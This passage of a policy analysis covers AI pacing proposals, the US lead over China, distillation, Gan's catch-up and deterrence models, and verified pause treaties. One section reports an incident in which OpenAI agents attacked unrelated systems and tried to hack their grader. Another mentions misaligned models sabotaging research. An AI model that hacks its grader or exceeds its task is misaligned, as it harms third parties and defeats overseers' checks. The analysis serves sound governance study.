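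Nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably refuses such orders. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI systems without the restriction. Checking this would take the kind of intrusive inspections that Coe and Vaynman found states reluctant to accept. Harmless-looking research could still lead to new weapons, and a restricted AI might help to build an unrestricted successor. Locking an AI's behaviour in place could also make accidents more likely, because its makers might later need to correct its goals and be unable to. Patell and Guest describe active shields and deposits as speculative, and doubt that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

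Even a perfect guarantee against American attack would do little to reassure a rival that expects the United States to lose control of its AI. The rival would want evidence that the AI was safe, or that development had slowed until it could be made safe.

### Is reassurance a concession?

Patell and Guest defend reassuring rivals against the possible objection that a leading state should not have to do so. They say the purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would do it great damage even if it won. In their view, the United States gives up only the ability to overpower its rivals, which it may never have wanted to use. They add that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

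Their answer works well for measures with small drawbacks. Suppose a war would do the United States 200 units of harm. Cutting the chance of war from 5 to 2 per cent would then prevent 6 units of expected harm, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent would prevent 0.6. A pledge or a new rule on notifying Congress might be worthwhile in both cases. A measure that itself does 3 units of harm is worthwhile only in the first, so anyone who shares Burdette's view that war is unlikely should reject it.

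The measures that a rival would find most convincing also have greater drawbacks than Patell and Guest's short answer suggests. An AI that refused to help design powerful weapons could leave the United States without them in a war that China started. The United States would lose access to chips held abroad if the host country changed sides. In such cases, it would give up some of its ability to defend itself along with its ability to dominate.

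Patell and Guest also admit that if the United States proved it could make binding promises, rivals might demand more of them. A rival that won a guarantee of its survival by hinting at sabotage might do the same to get chips or a slower American programme. The United States could reduce this risk by offering the guarantee before anyone threatened sabotage, and by limiting it to sovereignty, which the country has already promised to respect in the United Nations Charter.

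## Slowing down without China: the 2026 pacing proposals

In 2026 a growing number of people inside the American AI industry argued that the United States should slow down before it has any agreement with China. Most want to use part of the American lead to make AI safer while still staying ahead. Whether that is possible depends on how long the lead is and how much Chinese companies would also slow down if they had less American work to learn from.

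### Amodei's three steps

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of its capabilities without stopping development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. In September, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

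Amodei gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

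| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of an employee check a company's safety practices and training methods | Each company; Anthropic committed to it alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The companies, with help from their governments |
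| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments agree on limits and on ways to check them | China |

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. (He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that researchers need to study.)

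China has no part in coordination among democracies, but it limits how much they can slow down. Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This looks like a problem for his plan, because he wants a slowdown of a year or two and most estimates of the lead are much shorter.

Amodei would therefore also protect the US lead over China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked the government not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

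### Four ways to slow American companies

Amodei's September plan did not specify how to limit the rate of progress. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a research group, had suggested four possible limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the American government could impose some of them almost immediately.

- In a temporary pause, companies stop improving their best models. The government could enforce it by making them spend all their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) on serving customers.
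- Compute floors might require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- A model lag would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model with bad aims would then have no early chance to sabotage research or shape its successor.
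- A risk ceiling would limit the danger each company may create, as outside assessors judge it. The example is less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which could still add up to about 11 per cent in a year.

Under compute floors, companies would have to publish nearly everything they produced with their safety compute. Auditors would not have to decide which research counted as safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the results to its competitors. Lifland and colleagues like the risk ceiling best in principle, since it would let companies advance whenever they could show that doing so was safe. But they think it is the hardest to run well and the most exposed to a malicious or incompetent government.

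In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead want the government to prepare to slow automated AI research, but to act only once the research passes thresholds of severe risk. They are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Amodei proposed his own law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants companies to assess risks before training a model, host embedded evaluators, and submit models to independent testing, with the government able to block unsafe ones. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. La Nación's *Dario Amodei,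 de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Members of Congress have proposed both milder and stricter measures. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but a Trahan aide told Transformer (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*) that the final bill would. An auditor could then hold a company back, although the draft did not specify a pace of development. The bill would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to go further. Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down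 is not enough, has a stricter bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

### Support and suspicion

Soon after the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump and Beijing both rejected the plan.

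Many critics think Amodei wants rules that will benefit his own company. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 he compared Amodei's ideas to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these attacks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would come from institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and their associates. It adds that the company had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that if only firms with many lawyers can follow the rules, those firms will use the rules to keep others out.

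The support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis does little to answer this objection, because their companies are also established and could gain from rules that keep newcomers out. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from measures against distillation. But a government could choose the evaluators itself and exempt small companies. Anthropic has also accepted a delay that its rivals do not have to match, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hold them back.

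The blogger thezvi, who wants AI to slow down, raises a more practical doubt. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. States face the same difficulty when they let in arms inspectors.

None of these complaints bears on whether the United States can afford to slow down.

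### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 145 that November. The gap between American and Chinese models is the number of months from when an American model first reaches a given score to when a Chinese model does. Averaged over many models, it is about seven months. Single comparisons are less reliable because the likely range for one model's score can be wide. Kimi's ran from 142.8 to 147.0, almost as wide as the distance between its score and GPT-5's.

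Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The measured gap also depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Chinese companies may be training their models for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally.

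It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking or growing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could widen to nine months because of new obstacles to renting chips and distilling American models.

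All these figures measure how many months ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that number can differ from the number of months China will need to match today's American models. A government that wants to slow down needs the second number, which nobody can observe.

### How much of the lead China wins back by copying

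The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used compute to estimate the American lead, ChinaTalk reports. By its estimate, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute for AI as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the one that Epoch measured.

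Distillation works because American companies now spend more than half their compute on letting models learn by trial and error, which is expensive, while a Chinese company can train its model on the answers those models produce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that China's DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

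IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments, but those covered a small model on one test, which is limited evidence about the whole Chinese industry. The researcher Saif Khan similarly finds that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has also worked with IFP, so his result is not a fully independent check.

ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way a follower benefits from the leader's work. Chinese companies can also steal secrets, read about methods that work, and buy training materials months later at a fraction of the price.

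### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. American companies could limit what they put into new models, such as compute or AI-automated research. Or they could develop models as fast as before but test them longer before release.

Limits on inputs would cost some of the lead, but perhaps less than one would expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If the American companies gave up half the compute they use to develop models, their expected lead without diffusion would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. What remains after diffusion depends on whether China always wins back half the lead or always wins back 6.5 months:

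| Compute given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without diffusion | Lead if China wins back half | Lead if China wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

A follower seems more likely to close a constant share of the remaining gap, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on inputs would erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. The calculation is based on past experience, though, and China could gain far more than its compute would suggest if it alone let AI automate its research.

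Delaying releases could preserve the lead or even lengthen it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. If the American company instead waits until September to release it, the Chinese company goes another six months without outputs to learn from. Suppose this sets it back three months, so it matches the model the following January. The gap has then shrunk from seven months to four if measured from release, as Epoch measures it, but grown from nine months to twelve if measured from when the American company finished the model.

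But this kind of delay preserves the lead largely because it does not slow development. A company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Most of the incidents that alarmed the industry in 2026 happened while companies were using models internally, so a later release date would not have prevented them.

Companies can also block distillation directly. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. The defences might also push China towards independence. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can close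 the gap with rivals but makes it hard to overtake them.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this dependence into an equation. Let *F* be the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. While the follower is behind, its speed is

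$$\dot F_B = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F-F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed *a*<sub>B</sub> and grows over time *t* as the country acquires more compute. It also grows with *φ*, which measures how much research speeds up as models improve. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month.

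In a simplified example, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant rate. The follower is 100 points behind and moves at 16.7 points a month, which puts it six months behind. If 80 per cent of that speed comes from diffusion, the follower's own research adds 3.3 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month.

If the leader halts, the follower closes 69 points in the first six months. By then it has much less to copy, so it has slowed to 7.5 points a month. The last 31 points take about six more months, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch a leader that was six months ahead. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

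The 12-month figure, however, is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit it. In the full version of the model, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

IFP's estimate of compute suggests that this is too generous to the leader. In Gan's model, the follower does as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, but a 16-fold American advantage would leave China with about 6 per cent of American compute. When Gan runs the model with a follower that has roughly 7 per cent and still starts six months behind, the follower catches a halted leader in about nine months.

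A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that halts. In the simplified example, a leader that continues at half speed never loses its lead, but the gap shrinks towards 37.5 points. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in only seven months.

To be sure of keeping its lead, the leader must do at least as much capability research as the follower would do on its own at the same level. In Gan's calibration, this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 per cent it devotes to research at full speed. If the leader had only 16 times the follower's compute, and the follower also devoted half its compute to research, it would take about 3 per cent. Either way, the 5 per cent that Lifland and colleagues would leave for capability research is just about enough.

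This also makes Amodei's hope of an extra year or two look more realistic. At full speed, Gan's leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. With 5 per cent of its compute on capability research, it takes about 33 months under the same equations and is still ahead when it finishes. Its safety margin would be thin, though, because at the worst point the follower could catch up in 4.5 months if the leader halted.

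### How a domestic limit can raise the danger

Keeping the lead does not guarantee safety. In Gan's model a country creates danger both by using a capable model and by training a more capable one, and safety research reduces both kinds. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. Gan then changes the leader's policy while the follower keeps racing:

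| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Compute floors: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
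| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, the model lag and the risk ceiling make a catastrophe more likely than an open race does. Both measures reduce the risk from the leader's own AI, which the ceiling cuts from 75 to 65 per cent. But they slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower catches up while the leader waits, so two countries then have extremely capable AI, and the follower has done less to make its AI safe. Compute floors avoid much of this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

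This counts against the risk ceiling, which Lifland and colleagues consider the ideal policy. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research. That would be a kind of model lag, but much shorter than the nine months Lifland and colleagues suggest, so Gan's figure may overstate the danger of Amodei's proposal.

The finding depends on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe, for example by using its AI to stop the other country's dangerous project. In that case, any delay near the end prolongs the danger. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, the ceiling makes no difference and the lag helps slightly. A pause by the leader alone also achieves much less under this second assumption, leaving a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe.

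Sharing safety research would help more in that case. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the figure after a pause falls from 94 to 47 per cent. The rule that companies must publish their safety work could therefore be useful well beyond auditing, provided the follower cannot also use the publications to build stronger models.

Gan also tests measures like those Amodei wants to protect the lead. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.3. Security against copying looks more valuable partly because the follower in Gan's model relies heavily on copying. If blocked companies made up for the lost copying with their own research, as Zhang wants ByteDance to do, the leader might have less time than before.

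### Measurements and judgments

ChinaTalk and Gan agree that an American slowdown would slow China too, and that the United States could therefore slow down somewhat without losing its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement. Gan puts more weight on the limits of acting alone and asks what both countries would gain from stopping together.

Their conclusions are only as good as the numbers behind them:

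| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Seven-month gap | Test results, dated by public release |
| 16-fold compute advantage | An estimate that includes chips rented abroad |
| 13-month lead without distillation | Past growth of capabilities with compute |
| 6.5 months won back by distillation | A small number of experiments |
| 12 months to catch a halted leader | The AI Futures Project's judgment |
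| 81% of the follower's progress from diffusion | Gan's fit to the 12 months |
| 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI at full speed | The AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Follower half as good at safety research | Gan's assumption |

The evidence for the present gap is fairly good, but the evidence for how China would respond to a US slowdown is much weaker, because the United States has never slowed down long enough to find out. Gan's risk figures are the least certain. In the main version, where AI takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, the best pause by the leader alone would leave a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. If AI took 36 months, the chance would be 49 per cent.

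Even better numbers might not persuade Washington to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans treat many other Chinese strengths as signs that China is about to win, even when these have little to do with the most capable models. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible and has not said how much of it the United States should keep in reserve. Without such a figure, officials who fear China can always ask for a larger lead before agreeing to slow down.

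## A verified pause between the United States and China

A leader that pauses alone has only until its rival catches up, which takes 12 months in Gan's model. If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, so they can stop for longer. A joint pause of 12 months with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, Gan calculates, hardly better than the 29 per cent the leader can reach alone. But a joint pause of 24 months cuts it to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 per cent. (If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the 24-month figure is 79 per cent.)

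All of this assumes that neither country cheats. Two American research groups have designed agreements meant to hold even though each side would be tempted to cheat.

### Plan A: approach superintelligence slowly and in public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) presents "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Each country declares its chips and data centres, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Training resumes after long negotiations, but only in audited data centres. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restarts in 2040.

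While development continues, frontier companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. This lets governments see what each company is trying and helps dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. However, companies keep their models' weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies keep them secret because, in the scenario, only two months separate AI that beats top experts from superintelligence, so a secret project with stolen or published weights could reach superintelligence very quickly.

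To discourage violations, each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese sites, and China destroys its own chips rather than lose them. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres may tempt a rival to seize them, or lead their owner to destroy them in a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than as countries with their own interests. Both criticisms seem right. Still, unlike a promise, the arrangement deprives a country that leaves the deal of much of the compute it would need to exploit its freedom.

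*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has a different gap. It contains a great deal about making compute visible and destroying it, but almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. Suppose China considers a new training method safe and the United States does not. Under the plan they would talk and perhaps agree on a ban. If they couldn't agree, the United States would have to either tolerate the method or end the deal.

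### The MIRI treaty: stop while AI is still weak

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wants a much earlier stop. Its researchers' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes or make the treaty harder to verify.

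Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. An H100 might do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Anyone trying to reach it secretly in a month would have to hide a far larger group of chips.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
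|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Speed and secrecy of development, with a full pause from 2035 to 2040 | Size of training runs and dangerous research, from the start |
| Who checks | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres; outsiders who read the published research | A technical body set up by the coalition |
| What follows a violation | Talks, then the end of the deal and the destruction of exposed data centres | Members may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, if necessary, use force |
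| When it ends | 2040, or later if AI is still not safe | When development can proceed safely |

MIRI's draft lists its own drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian government. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

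The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete stop, which it calls "Plan S", but thinks even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It points out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years. A collapse would restart the race, perhaps in worse conditions, so the Project would rather use the years of agreement to develop stronger AI carefully and learn how to control it. This plan is better only if stronger AI helps safety research more than it adds to the danger. Otherwise, it is better to stop earlier, even if the stop might not last.

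### How inspectors could check

In both designs, each government first declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that governments could do this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location, but this method is less advanced. Nvidia has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to identify the building it is in.

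Next, inspectors have to know what the declared chips are doing. This is easiest if the chips are switched off. If a country wants to keep serving customers during a pause, inspectors have to distinguish that work from training, which is much harder.

One promising method measures the electric current supplied to AI chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and serving. He then fitted a model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recording windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he hid short bursts of training among ordinary work, it detected all 188, typically within three seconds.

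The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors record its "normal" work can cause the monitor to classify training as normal. Inspectors would therefore need to control that first recording.

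Start-ups are trying other methods. Lucid Computing is building software that would run in a protected part of the chip and report to outsiders only whether the chip is being used for training. Amodo Design re-runs pieces of a data centre's declared work and compares the results. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) notes that both methods rely on the inspected party's cooperation and that neither can detect training in an undeclared data centre.

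A slowdown is harder to audit than a stop. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and that auditors add up the share spent on making models more capable. They warn that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, the error is tolerable for a rule that cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent, but it is larger than the entire 5 per cent that compute floors would leave for such research.

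The last step is to look for undeclared sites. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can compare total production with the number countries declare. If factories have made 10 million chips and countries declare 9.9 million, 100,000 are missing. Running them together would take more than 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with official announcements and found that the two often differed, so satellites add independent evidence. A cheat could still split the chips among many small buildings, and then governments would depend on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

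| Task | Usable now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | Inspectors, cameras, sales records | Chips that prove which building they are in |
| Confirm that they are not training | Switching them off | Current sensors, re-running work, reports from the chip |
| Check how companies divide their compute | Companies' own logs | Audits that withstand deliberate fraud |
| Find hidden sites | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | A reliable way to find small, scattered sites |

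### Is it true that nobody can verify limits on AI?

Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" is true of only some limits. If the United States and China agreed today to stop training, they could check most of the pause with inspectors and satellites, but they would probably have to shut their data centres, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Without those tools, a pause would be much more expensive, but the two countries could still check most of it.

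*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years. The US government still considers the tools too immature for a treaty. That is a fair description of most of them, but it is a reason to fund their development now, as Fist and colleagues recommend, rather than give up on limits.

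Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year for a ban on all nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and did not come from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. The essay adds that better AI would help inspectors detect cheating and work out secrets from the same data. That would worsen the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

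China also distrusts American tools. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A sensor outside the chip, like Kimpson's, might be more acceptable because each side could build its own. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores what the two countries could check together, but this research is still far from an actual joint inspection.

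### Why an agreement runs out of time

Even good monitoring is useful only if one side can respond before the other's breakout succeeds. Gan works out how much monitoring two governments would need and whether they would pay for it.

In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

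| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own programme, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cooperation yields 2.5, so cheating is worth less on average if the chance of being caught in time is above 32 per cent.

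Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay more than that. The most they will buy is therefore an *m* of 1.5/27, or one exposure every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of exposure reaches 32 per cent only if the window is at least

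$$w=\frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{1.5/27}\approx 6.89\ \text{months}$$

Gan calls this the critical window. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret, so the agreement works. But both countries keep building data centres while model development is paused, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to overtake. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

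| Terms | Critical window (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 6.89 | 10.9 |

In Gan's simulation, matched safety research makes the pause safer by cutting the remaining risk by about a third. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so the countries have more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in his example survives almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

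A slow response greatly shortens cooperation. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

Deterrence in this game is also a weak kind of safety, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. That would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. A leading state that feared a rival's breakout could destroy it would probably not accept a 68 per cent chance that cheating would succeed, even if the game made cheating unattractive.

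### When the two countries are nearly equal

Gan finds that similar rivals have less time, because a follower that relies on its own research, unlike one that copies, does not slow down as it closes the gap. If China had as much compute as the United States and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the base cost of monitoring. An agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be only 3.45 months.

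If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the country that cheats ahead, so cooperation depends on how large a lead a country would need to dominate the other. If it needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation never starts.

This counts against one of Plan A's main attractions. Published algorithms would help China and many companies catch up, making the parties more alike. Plan A's five-year pause is also far longer than any of Gan's dates. But in Gan's equations the response window shrinks because cheats have more compute each year, and Plan A's chip controls could prevent that. If inspectors track every new chip and new data centres sit within the rival's reach, a secret project would have only the compute it hid at the start, and the window would stop shrinking.

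The hidden stock of chips still matters. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the share of chips under control at 98.5 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives about 99 per cent in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Gan's follower catches up in 12 months by copying most of the research it needs, and it does only as much itself as the leader could do with just under 1 per cent of its compute. A missing 1 per cent could therefore be enough for a breakout that takes about a year, so governments would have to keep looking for hidden chips throughout the pause.

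### What Gan's game leaves out

The game includes the financial cost of monitoring but omits the risk of exposing secrets, which is Coe and Vaynman's main explanation for why states refuse inspection. Monitoring in the game also never produces a false alarm. A real government would have to decide whether to restart a dangerous race based on ambiguous evidence, and might wait too long or respond to a violation that never happened.

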